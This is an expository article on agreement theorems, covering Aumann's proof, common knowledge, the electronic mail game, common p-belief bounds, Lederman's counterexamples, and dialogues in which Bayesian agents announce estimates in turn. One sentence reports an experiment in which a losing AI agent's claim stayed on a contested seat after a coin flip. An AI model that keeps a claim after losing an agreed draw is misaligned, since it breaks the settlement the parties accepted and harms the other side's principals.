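# Agreement Theorems and the Speed at which Communicating Bayesian Agents Converge on Shared Probabilities

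## Background: priors, private information and common knowledge

Agreement theorems are mathematical results about people who have different information and still cannot go on holding different probabilities. They draw on probability theory and game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. The literature on them starts from Robert Aumann's four-page note *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The theorems have an obvious application to disputes. Suppose Alice and Bob lead rival sides that both want a prize they cannot divide, such as a throne. Instead of fighting for it, they could draw lots at odds that match each side's chance of winning the fight, and keep whatever the fight would have destroyed. But to set the odds they have to agree on those chances.

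A draw of this kind is a lottery settlement, an idea political scientists have taken seriously. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that when a dispute has only two possible outcomes, choosing between them at random would in principle create a compromise, and that Mafia families had apparently kept the peace by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explained why both sides should prefer a draw to a fight. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to either side, Alice's side would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would ruin a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to Alice and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to Bob, while a draw at the same odds is worth 60 and 40. In Powell's view, the obstacle is that the loser of the draw may refuse to give up the prize. Something similar happened in the experiments of *Trilemma*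 (2026), where AI agents acting for different people had to settle who took a contested seat. A coin flip or a drawing of lots came up in 11 of 80 runs, but the agents flipped the coin in only two. In one of those two, the losing agent's claim stayed on the seat anyway.

Powell's arithmetic also assumes that both sides put Alice's chances at 0.6. They may disagree, for either of two reasons. Each side may have private information, so that Alice knows things about her own side that Bob does not, and vice versa. Or the two may have started from different assumptions, so that they would disagree even after telling each other everything. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same distinction for forecasts by language models, treating separately the models that share their starting assumptions but see different signals, and the models that hold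 different beliefs about the same input. Fearon also listed bias and the complexity of war as sources of disagreement, but he counted only private information as a way for fully rational leaders to disagree. He was following the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. Whether Harsanyi was right matters because conversation can remove a difference in information, but it is much less clear what it can do about a difference in starting assumptions.

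### States, priors and estimates

A small model makes these ideas precise. A state of the world is a description that settles every question that matters to the agents, and exactly one state is the true one. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* treats each state as a group of situations that differ only in ways irrelevant to the case.

Alice's side holds the better ground. In calm weather it loses only if Bob has reserves and Alice has none. In a storm neither side can move its reserves, and the result depends on the wind, which neither Alice nor Bob can predict. This gives six states, four in calm weather and two in a storm.

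| State | Weather | Who has reserves | Prior probability | Would Alice's side win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm | Alice only | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | calm | both | 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | calm | neither | 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | calm | Bob only | 0.3 | no |
| 5 | storm | makes no difference | 0.1 | yes |
| 6 | storm | makes no difference | 0.1 | no |

An event is a set of states. For example, "Alice's side would win" is the event {1, 2, 3, 5}. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the states before receiving any private information, and a common prior is a prior that all the agents share. If Alice and Bob both start with the probabilities in the fourth column, they have a common prior, and both initially give Alice's side a 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 chance of winning.

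Each agent has an information partition, which divides the states into cells so that every state is in exactly one cell. The agent then learns only which cell contains the true state. Both agents can see the weather, but each knows only their own reserves. So in calm weather, Alice can tell states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, but she cannot tell 1 from 2. Bob can tell 1 and 3 from 2 and 4.

Conditioning is the rule for turning a prior and a cell into a new probability. The agent throws out every state outside the cell and rescales what remains so that it adds up to one. If p is the prior, A the event and P the agent's cell, the new probability is

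p(A and P) / p(P),

where "A and P" is the set of states that lie in both. The result is the agent's estimate of A, which statisticians call the posterior. For a quantity that varies from state to state, such as the share of a harbour's trade that Alice's side would end up with, the estimate is the average over the cell, weighted by the prior.

| Agent | What the agent sees | Cell | Estimate that Alice's side would win |
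|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | calm, she has reserves | {1, 2} | 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 |
| Alice | calm, she has none | {3, 4} | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Alice | storm | {5, 6} | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Bob | calm, he has none | {1, 3} | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 |
| Bob | calm, he has reserves | {2, 4} | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Bob | storm | {5, 6} | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |

Suppose the true state is 2, so the day is calm and both sides have reserves. Alice is certain that her side would win, while Bob gives her side a probability of 0.25 and his own 0.75. No single probability distribution is consistent with both views. Yet neither of them has made a mistake. They started with the same prior and conditioned correctly, and their probabilities differ only because they have different private information.

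### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

In this model, an agent knows an event when the event contains every state in the agent's cell. For example, the event "the day is calm and at least one side has reserves" is {1, 2, 4}. In state 2, Alice knows this event because it contains her cell {1, 2}, and Bob knows it because it contains his cell {2, 4}. An event is mutual knowledge when every agent knows it.

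That does not describe what the agents know about each other's knowledge. Alice cannot rule out state 1, in which Bob has no reserves. In that state his cell is {1, 3}, so he cannot rule out that neither side has any. So although Alice and Bob both know the event, Alice does not know that Bob knows it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the event is mutual knowledge at the first level but not at the second, which requires everyone to know that everyone knows it. An event is common knowledge when it is mutual knowledge at every level, however high.

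The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge at length in 1969. Nobody can check its infinite list of levels one by one, but Aumann gave a way to check them all at once using the two partitions. One partition coarsens another if it merges some of the other's cells and splits none. Putting all six states in one cell coarsens both Alice's partition and Bob's, but loses more information than necessary. Aumann's method uses the finest common coarsening, which merges only as much as it must to coarsen both.

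One can find the finest common coarsening by starting from the true state and alternating between the two agents' cells. From state 2, Alice's cell {1, 2} adds state 1. Bob's cells for states 1 and 2 are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which add states 3 and 4. Alice's cells for these four states are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which add nothing, so the search stops at {1, 2, 3, 4}. A search from state 5 stops immediately at {5, 6}. The finest common coarsening therefore consists of {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the whole merged cell that includes that state.

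This agrees with the endless list because each step of the search corresponds to one more link in the chain "Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows". For example, a state is reachable in two steps, starting with Alice, if she considers it possible that Bob considers that state possible. An event is therefore common knowledge exactly when it contains every reachable state, since omitting one would make some statement in the list false.

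In state 2, the calm weather is the only fact in the example that is common knowledge. Alice's reserves are not common knowledge, and neither is her estimate, which is 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0.4 in states 3 and 4. In a storm, it is common knowledge that both estimates are 0.5.

A public statement can add to what is common knowledge even when everyone already knows that it is true. Suppose that in state 2 a neutral observer, who both rivals know to be reliable, announces in front of them that at least one side has reserves. Both already knew this, and neither changes their estimate. But it is now common knowledge that the state is not 3, so the merged cell shrinks to {1, 2, 4}. Before the announcement, Alice would have learned nothing if Bob had admitted that he did not know whether she had reserves, since in calm weather he never knows. After it, she would learn from the same admission that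 he has reserves, because if he had none, he would have concluded from the announcement that she did.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes the well-known muddy children puzzle with a hundred children, all of whom have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other ninety-nine foreheads but not their own. A teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks the children who know their own is muddy to stand up. Nobody stands until the hundredth time, when they all do.

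### What an honest Bayesian agent assumes

Work on agreement usually concerns what Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, calls "honest, rational Bayesian agents". A Bayesian agent starts from a prior and revises it by conditioning on new information.

The first assumption is that the agent conditions exactly. With six states, this takes only simple arithmetic. But if describing a state takes n bits, there can be 2ⁿ states, and Aaronson remarks that for n = 10,000 the calculation is obviously too much to ask of anyone.

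The agent also reports its estimates truthfully, and the others trust the reports. In Aumann's account, two people's estimates become common knowledge if they "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other", but not if the listener doubts an honest report. These are strong assumptions for rivals. Fearon's explanation of war rests partly on the fact that a leader may get a better bargain by misstating his own side's strength.

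Finally, each agent knows the other's partition, so Alice knows what Bob would see in each state, but not what he has seen. Aaronson points out that without this knowledge, messages between them are useless, because neither can work out what a message implies. If Bob hears that Alice's estimate is 1, he can't conclude that she has reserves unless he knows which cells would lead her to that number.

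The assumption looks far too strong, and the standard defence is to include more in the description of each state. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has a spy in her camp who would tell him about her reserves. Then the model needs two versions of state 2, one with a spy and one without. Bob's cell is well defined in each, and Alice's doubt is represented by a cell of hers that contains both. Aumann held that the assumption involves no loss of generality, since a full description of a state already includes who learns what.

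A drawback of this defence is that every such doubt multiplies the number of states. Aaronson raises the further difficulty that, if each agent's brain stores n bits, an agent who reasons about every possible state of both brains would seem to need more than n bits. He replies that only a small part of anyone's brain bears on a given topic, and that people have few ways of learning about each other's opinions of each other's opinions, so the higher levels should stay simple. But he leaves the puzzle unresolved.

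Lederman points out that Aumann's set-up also assumes common knowledge of which prior the agents share, that everyone updates by conditioning, that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody ever updates on a falsehood. He weakens these assumptions one at a time and builds, for each, a case in which two agents share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's estimates, and disagree. In all of his cases the agents condition correctly on true information, but they lack common knowledge that everyone does so. The usual argument for a common prior, that people with the same evidence should believe the same things, gives no reason to think that they have this common knowledge. So to guarantee agreement, Alice and Bob must be honest Bayesians and also have common knowledge that they are.

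Under these assumptions, Aumann's theorem implies that agents with a common prior cannot hold different estimates once those estimates are common knowledge. Alice and Bob, in state 2 with estimates of 1 and 0.25, would still need to know how to reach agreement by talking, how many messages and how much computation that would take, and whether their shared estimate would be any good. Since they are rivals, it is also unclear whether they would converge at all, and whether AI agents in their place would do any better.

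## Why common knowledge of estimates forces them to be equal

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates are equal. This holds even if they have quite different information and reveal none of it beyond the estimates themselves. The proof takes five lines, and Aumann published it with some diffidence because he thought the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the right framework.

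Let A be the event that Alice's side would win, p the common prior, and P the merged cell that contains the true state. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of P. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate of A is a and Bob's is b.

1. Since Alice's estimate is common knowledge, it is a at every state in P, and not only at the true one.
2. P consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, because merging cells never splits one. Call these cells P₁, P₂ and so on. In each of them p(A and Pⱼ) / p(Pⱼ) = a, so p(A and Pⱼ) = a × p(Pⱼ).
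3. Alice's cells do not overlap, and together they fill P. Adding up the equations from line 2 therefore gives p(A and P) = a × p(P).
4. P also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same steps give p(A and P) = b × p(P).
5. Hence a and b both equal p(A and P) / p(P).

The shared estimate is the probability that someone would give who knew only what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob.

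Lines 2 to 4 are about the average of each agent's estimate over P, and these averages match even when the estimates differ. In the example with the reserves, Alice's estimate on a calm day is 1 in a cell with prior probability 0.3 and 0.4 in a cell with prior probability 0.5, which averages to (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.625. Bob's is 1 or 0.25, each with prior probability 0.4, which also averages to 0.625. Both averages have to equal the probability of A on a calm day. Common knowledge adds only that neither estimate varies within P, so each estimate equals its average. The common prior matters because it gives both averages the same weights.

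The same reasoning works for some decisions. *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) retells a story about two detectives who trained at the same police school and investigate a murder separately. The night before the arrest, they tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but none of their clues. If their plans are then common knowledge, they will arrest the same person. This follows only if their shared training satisfies a rule that estimates satisfy automatically. Under this rule, a detective who would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain should arrest him without having the stain tested. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that, for decisions, the proof applies this rule to states of information that no detective could be in.

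### Knowing each other's estimates is not enough

Aumann gave a small case in which two agents know each other's estimates and the estimates still differ. It has four equally likely states.

| State | Would Alice's side win? | Alice's cell | Alice's estimate | Bob's cell | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | yes | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| β | no | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
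| γ | no | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | yes | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

Suppose the true state is α. Bob knows that Alice's estimate is 1/2, since it is 1/2 in every state. Alice knows that the state is α or β, and Bob's estimate is 1/3 in both, so she knows his estimate too. She also knows that he knows hers.

The estimates are not common knowledge because Bob does not know that Alice knows his estimate. He cannot rule out γ, and in γ, Alice could not rule out δ, where his estimate would be 1. So as far as Bob can tell, Alice may be unsure whether his estimate is 1/3 or 1.

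The estimates can differ if even one link in the chain of knowledge is missing. Starting from α, we reach β through Alice's cell, γ through Bob's and then δ through Alice's, so P contains all four states. Bob's estimate varies within P, so line 1 of the proof does not apply to it. Its average over P is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which equals Alice's estimate, as it must. Alice and Bob would reach a common estimate if they announced their estimates in turn.

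### Messages that can go missing

An announcement made face to face becomes common knowledge at once if both parties trust it, but a message sent over a channel that sometimes loses messages does not. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies two players who want to coordinate when only one of them learns what the situation is.

Suppose Alice may receive news that calls for joint action. If she does, her computer automatically emails Bob's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Afterwards, Alice and Bob each see how many messages their own computer sent.

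Let n be the total number of messages sent, with n = 0 if there was no news. If Alice's computer sent one message, either that message was lost (n = 1) or Bob's reply was (n = 2). Her cells are therefore {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, while Bob's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. At n = 2 Bob knows the news, at n = 3 Alice knows that he knows it, and at n = 4 he knows that she knows this. Each message that arrives adds one more level of knowledge. But starting from n = 4, Alice's cell {3, 4} leads to 3, Bob's {2, 3} leads to 2, Alice's {1, 2} leads to 1, and Bob's {0, 1} leads to 0, where there was no news. The same happens from any other n, so the news never becomes common knowledge, however many messages arrive.

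Rubinstein showed that the difference between many confirmations and common knowledge can greatly affect what players do. Suppose that Alice and Bob each lose more by acting alone than they gain by acting together, that news is unlikely, and that Alice does nothing when there is none. If Bob hears nothing, he does nothing, because the likeliest explanation is that there was no news. If Alice has sent one message and received no reply, and each message has a 1% chance of vanishing, the probability that hers vanished and Bob heard nothing is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.503. This is high enough that she doesn't act. After Bob sends one reply and hears nothing back, the probability that his reply vanished is the same, so he doesn't act either, and the argument repeats for every number of messages. In this equilibrium neither ever acts on the news, even after a hundred confirmations.

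This is less of a problem for agreement than for joint action, because an estimate can be slightly off, whereas a player either acts or does not.

### Nearly common knowledge

In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with p-belief, where an agent p-believes an event if it assigns the event a probability of at least p. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it is true. An event C is common p-belief at a state if some p-evident event E contains that state and everyone p-believes C throughout E. As with common knowledge, this is equivalent to an infinite list of conditions: everyone p-believes C, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes C, and so on.

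Monderer and Samet proved that if the agents' estimates are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to 1 − p. With p = 0.95, the estimates can therefore differ by at most 0.05 rather than 0.1. Neeman's bound also limits the gap when 0 < p ≤ 0.5, where the earlier bound allows any gap.

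His proof keeps the averaging step and replaces P with two large events that mostly overlap. Let E be the p-evident event, and let Alice's event be all the states where she p-believes E. This event consists of whole cells of her partition, and her estimate is a in each of them, so the probability of A given her event is a. Bob's event is defined the same way, and the probability of A given it is b. At least a fraction p of each event's probability lies inside the other. Let x be the probability of A given their overlap. Outside the overlap, the probability of A could be anything from 0 to 1, so a and b both lie between px and px + (1 − p) and differ by at most 1 − p.

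Neeman also found a case that reaches the bound. It has three states with prior probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, and Alice's side wins in the first two. Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, and Bob's are {1} and {2, 3}. In state 2 Alice is certain that her side wins, while Bob's estimate is 9/10. Each gives probability 9/10 to state 2, which is the only state with this pair of estimates, so the estimates are common 0.9-belief. They differ by 0.1, which is the bound.

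Aumann's theorem is the case p = 1. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends the result to agents whose beliefs are represented by plausibility measures, which generalize probabilities.

Common p-belief is a stronger condition than approximate agreement requires. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) considered a version of Rubinstein's message example in which the news is very likely from the start, say 99%. The news still never becomes common p-belief for any p of a half or more. Yet if Alice and Bob had never looked at their screens, each would have believed the news with probability 0.99 and known that the other did, so their extra information prevented the common belief. Morris therefore used weak common p-belief, which an event satisfies if it would be common p-belief were the agents to ignore some of what they know. He showed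 that this weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for approximate agreement. A lossy channel can thus prevent two people from coordinating even when their estimates remain close.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the shortfall from common knowledge with two numbers. An event C is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two conditions hold:

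- each agent can pick out B almost exactly, meaning that some event the agent can always recognise differs from B by at most a fraction δ of B's probability;
- at most a fraction ε of B's probability lies outside C.

When δ and ε are both zero, (δ, ε)-common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge. If the exact estimates are (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, they differ by at most (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ). When δ and ε are both 0.05, this bound is about 0.14.

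With finitely many states, (δ, ε)-common knowledge adds little to weak common p-belief, because each can be converted into the other, as Pawlowitsch and colleagues show. Weak common 0.95-belief becomes (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ and ε both about 0.053, which limits the gap to 0.15. This limit is three times Neeman's because it rests on a weaker assumption.

The new definition is more useful for quantities that vary continuously. Any exact estimate of such a quantity usually has probability zero, so it cannot be common knowledge in the ordinary sense. Pawlowitsch and colleagues therefore let the agents have common knowledge of ranges. If it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.7, it cannot also be common knowledge that Bob's lies between 0.4 and 0.5, because the ranges have to overlap.

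They also prove a version based on how well the agents can guess each other's estimates. If Alice and Bob can each guess the other's estimate with a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the root-mean-square gap between their estimates is at most 0.1. The guessing error must be much smaller than the bound on the gap, but noisy communication can meet this condition, and Pawlowitsch and colleagues apply their results to that case.

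### What the proof takes for granted

All these results relax common knowledge of the estimates. Lederman kept it and relaxed the four background assumptions instead. Aumann's proof needs all four to hold throughout P, not only at the true state.

The proof uses the same prior at every state in P. In Lederman's first case there are six states, and the event is that the state is even. Alice has a uniform prior and learns whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, so her estimate is always 1/2. Bob learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In the first three states his prior is also uniform, and his estimate is 1/3. In the last three his prior makes state 5 four times as likely as each of the others, and his estimate is again 1/3. So it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, although in state 1 they have the same prior. If Bob's prior were uniform in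 every state, his estimate in the last three would be 2/3, and his average estimate would be 1/2.

Common knowledge that the agents share a prior is not enough to force their estimates to be equal. Lederman built another case in which the agents have this common knowledge but do not have common knowledge of which prior they share, and their estimates are 2/3 and 1/2.

Line 2 assumes that agents condition correctly in every cell of P, including the cells they are not in. Suppose Alice and Bob again have a uniform prior over six states, and each estimates the probability that the state is 1 or 6. Alice learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and her estimate is 1/3 either way. Bob learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. In {1, 2} he correctly estimates 1/2. In {3, 4, 5, 6} he should estimate 1/4, but he overrates state 6 and again estimates 1/2. In state 1 Bob makes no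 mistake, but Alice cannot rule out state 3, where he would.

Line 3 assumes that an agent's cells do not overlap, but they can overlap if an agent may know something without knowing that she knows it. In Lederman's example, Alice sees a rectangle from too far away to notice differences of less than 0.6 centimetres in height or width. If it measures 10 by 10, she can rule out 11 by 10.5. But she cannot rule out 10.5 by 10.5, and if it measured that, she could not rule out 11 by 10.5. So she does not know that she has ruled it out. Given the possible rectangles in the example, her estimate that she is looking at one of the extreme sizes is always 1/2, while Bob, who sees nothing, puts it at 5/8. Adding up her cells counts the rectangles in the middle more than once, because they belong to several cells.

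Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, showed that the agreement theorem still holds when agents can fail to know something without knowing that they don't know it.

Line 3 also assumes that the cells fill P, so nobody ever rules out the true state. Suppose there are two equally likely states, α and β, and Alice is certain of β whichever is true, while Bob has no information. It is common knowledge that Alice gives α probability 0 and Bob gives it 1/2. If the state is β, Alice is right, and they disagree only because Bob thinks she may be wrong. Lederman considers this perhaps the most intuitive way for rational people to go on disagreeing, since people very often think others may be mistaken. His cases also show that lasting public disagreement does not prove that the parties have different priors.

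An artificial agent could fail any of the four conditions. The last is probably the easiest to fail, since a forged message, a faulty sensor or a false entry in the agent's memory would make it condition on something untrue. The condition also fails if the other agent merely thinks such an error possible. Exact conditioning often takes too much computation for a machine, as it does for a person. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studied agents with a common prior who would like to condition exactly but lack the computing power. If their estimates pass some easily computed consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree about an average error. That error does not depend on the state of the world, so more information about the world would not settle their disagreement about it.

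Two copies of one program could have common knowledge that they started with the same prior, yet neither might be able to say what that prior was. Lederman's agents end up at 2/3 and 1/2 in this situation. Introspection should be easy for a program that keeps a searchable log of its evidence, but much harder if the evidence is reflected only in the weights of a neural network. Programs may also have an advantage over people, because two programs that can read each other's code can check each other's updating if the code is simple enough to analyse.

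The maximum gap between the estimates depends on how much of P the failure affects. Suppose Alice always conditions correctly, and Bob fails to do so only in cells that hold a share η of P's probability. The probability of A is b in his other cells and a over the whole of P, so the two estimates can differ by at most η. In the example with two equally likely states, lowering the prior probability of α to 0.01 would shrink the gap from 0.5 to 0.01. But η is a share of P, which contains everything that Alice and Bob have not publicly ruled out. Even if Alice is almost sure that Bob reasons correctly, the possible gap will be large if the situations in which he reasons incorrectly make up much of P.

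## How taking turns to announce estimates ends in agreement

Two estimates must be equal if they are common knowledge, but Alice and Bob start out not knowing each other's numbers. On a calm day when both sides have reserves, Alice puts her side's chance of winning at 1 and Bob puts it at 0.25. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that if two agents have a common prior and their information partitions have finitely many cells, they will converge on a single number by taking turns announcing their current estimates, without ever mentioning their evidence.

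This standard protocol uses the set S of states that nobody has publicly ruled out. S starts as the merged cell that contains the true state. Each turn has three steps.

1. The speaker announces her current estimate.
2. Everyone knows her partition, so everyone can work out what she would have announced at each state in S. They strike out the states where she would have announced a different number.
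3. The listener conditions on what remains of his cell. This gives him a new estimate, and it is his turn to speak.

On the calm day, S starts as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Alice announces 1. She would have announced 0.4 in states 3 and 4, so her announcement removes them from S. Bob's cell was {2, 4}, and only state 2 remains, so he also announces 1. He would have done the same in state 1, so Alice never finds out whether he has reserves. Bob moves from 0.25 to 1 in one step because he takes Alice's number as evidence of what she has seen, rather than looking for a compromise.

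### Why the exchange stops, and why it stops in agreement

Every informative announcement removes at least one state from S. Since S is finite, only finitely many announcements can be informative, so eventually someone makes one that removes no states.

Suppose that Bob has just announced b, and that Alice then announces a, which removes no states from S. Her estimate must be a at every state in S, because her announcement would have removed any state where it differed. Bob's estimate is b at every state in S, because his announcement removed the others. S is made up of whole cells of Alice's current partition and also of whole cells of Bob's, so summing over the cells, as in the proof of Aumann's theorem, shows that a and b both equal p(A and S) / p(S). Neither agent will learn anything from further announcements, so their estimates stay equal.

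The first announcement can rule out nothing and still leave the agents in disagreement. Each later announcement either ends the disagreement or gives new information, which rules out at least one whole cell of the speaker's partition. This limits the length of the dialogue, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) puts the limit at fewer steps than the two agents' partitions have cells in total.

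### Two worked dialogues

Aumann's four-state example shows how an agent can reveal new information by repeating the same estimate. Alice's cells are again {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and Bob's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. Alice's side wins in α and δ, and the true state is α.

Alice first announces 1/2. She would have said this in either of her cells, so Bob learns nothing. Bob answers 1/3, which rules out δ, because he would have said 1 there. Alice says 1/2 again, and this time Bob can rule out γ. If Alice had been in {γ, δ}, Bob's answer would have left her with only γ, and she would have said 0. Bob is left with {α, β}, so he also says 1/2 and the dialogue ends.

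The second case comes from the last paragraph of Aumann's 1976 note. Alice and Bob want to estimate the probability that a coin will land heads on the next toss. They know nothing about its bias, so their common prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, someone who has seen h heads in n tosses should estimate (h + 1) / (n + 2). In the simplest version, which *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* retells, Alice privately sees one head and Bob one tail. They announce 2/3 and 1/3, each deduces what the other saw, and both change their estimates to 1/2.

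Aumann then supposed that neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. For example, suppose each has seen either one toss or four, independently and with equal probability. Alice saw HHHT and Bob saw HTTT, and they announce their estimates simultaneously.

| Round | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 16/29 | 13/29 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Three heads in four tosses give an estimate of 4/6, the same as a single head. By symmetry, when Alice hears 1/3, she knows that Bob saw either a single tail or one head in four tosses. She weighs these possibilities using her own tosses. The probability of her sequence together with a single tail is the average of x³(1 − x)² over all biases x, which is 1/60. One head in four tosses can happen in four orders, so its probability together with her sequence is four times the average of x⁴(1 − x)⁴, or 2/315. The two probabilities are in the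 ratio 21 to 8. If Bob saw a single tail, together they have seen three heads and two tails, and the estimate should be 4/7. If he saw four tosses, they have seen four heads and four tails, and it should be 1/2. Her new estimate is (21 × 4/7 + 8 × 1/2) / 29 = 16/29, or about 0.55.

Bob reasons the same way about Alice. If she had seen only a single head, she would now have announced 47/98, or about 0.48, so he infers from her 16/29 that she saw four tosses. Alice infers from his 13/29 that he also saw four tosses. Both then know that there were four heads and four tails.

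### Stubborn repetition and instant agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for any n, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 rounds and then agree. But they also proved that, with probability 1, the agents converge in a single step on the estimate they would have reached by sharing all their information.

A case with n = 3 needs nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Alice's side wins in states 1, 5 and 9, and the true state is 1.

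| Speaker | Announcement | States removed | What the speaker would have announced there | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | none | | 1 to 9 |
| Bob | 1/4 | 9 | 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/4 | 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | none | | 1 to 3 |

Every announcement before Bob's last one rules out some states, even though Alice and Bob appear to ignore each other for two rounds before Bob adopts Alice's estimate. The early announcements rule out states that both agents already knew to be false, so neither estimate moves. They change only what each agent knows about the other's knowledge, as with the muddy children who stay seated for ninety-nine rounds. Bob changes his estimate only when an announcement rules out state 4, which he had considered possible. The same pattern occurs with n² states when each of Alice's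 cells has n states and each of Bob's, except the last, has n + 1.

This example depends on coincidences. Alice's estimate is exactly 1/3 in all three of her cells, so Bob learns nothing from her first announcement. In the four-state case, her estimate is exactly 1/2 in both cells. If the prior there were slightly uneven, with 0.26 on α, 0.24 on β and 0.25 on each of the other two states, her estimate would be 0.52 in one cell and 0.5 in the other. When she announced 0.52, Bob would know her cell and immediately announce 0.52 too.

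If someone picked the prior at random from all the possible ones, two cells would almost never give exactly the same estimate, just as two randomly chosen real numbers are almost never equal. Cells in which Alice is certain of the result can share an estimate, but then Bob needs to know nothing more. Otherwise, Alice's estimate tells Bob which cell she is in, so one step is enough with probability 1. This probability is over priors, so it doesn't guarantee that one step is enough in a particular model with built-in symmetries, such as fair dice or equally likely states.

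The result also relies on announcing estimates with unlimited digits. If Alice and Bob round to one decimal place, her 0.52 and 0.50 both become 0.5, and the dialogue is again 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, Hanson (2002) describes the trade-off. Some kinds of announcement usually produce agreement in one step but may need an enormous amount of information in that step, while others need only a few bits each but may need an enormous number of announcements. So the number of rounds is not very informative unless one also counts the length of the messages.

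Who speaks first can also matter. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives an example with six equally likely situations arranged in two rows and three columns. Alice learns the row and Bob learns the column. If one of the values the paper leaves open is 1/2, the probabilities that Alice's side wins are as follows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
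| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The truth is row 1, column 1. If Alice starts, she announces 1/3, whereas in row 2 she would have announced 1/2. Bob now knows the row as well as the column, and they agree on 1. If Bob starts, he announces 1/2, which rules out only column 3. Alice's estimate is then 1/2 in either row, so they settle on 1/2. The protocol guarantees agreement but not a good estimate.

### Nobody can announce which way the other will disagree

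Alice may be able to predict privately whether Bob's estimate will be higher or lower than hers. On the calm day she has reserves and her estimate is 1. Bob's estimate is 1 if he has no reserves, which she thinks has probability 2/3, and 0.25 if he has them. She therefore expects his estimate to be 0.75 on average, which is lower than hers. If she had no reserves, her estimate would be 0.4 and she would expect his to be 0.55 on average, which is higher.

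Suppose she tells him that she expects his estimate to be lower than hers. He infers that she has evidence she hasn't revealed, and he raises his estimate to 1. Her forecast was reasonable before she announced it, but the announcement made it wrong.

Hanson proved that this always happens. Let X be Alice's estimate now, Y Bob's estimate at some later time, and Z her current expectation of Y. If she reliably tells him by then whether Z is above X, or whether Z is below X, then Z must equal X. The proof again uses averages, this time over the merged cell for what Alice knows now and what Bob will know later. Over that cell, X and Y both average to the probability of the event, and Z has the same average as Y, so Z − X averages to zero. If it is common knowledge that Z − X is never negative, or that it is never positive, it must be zero throughout the cell.

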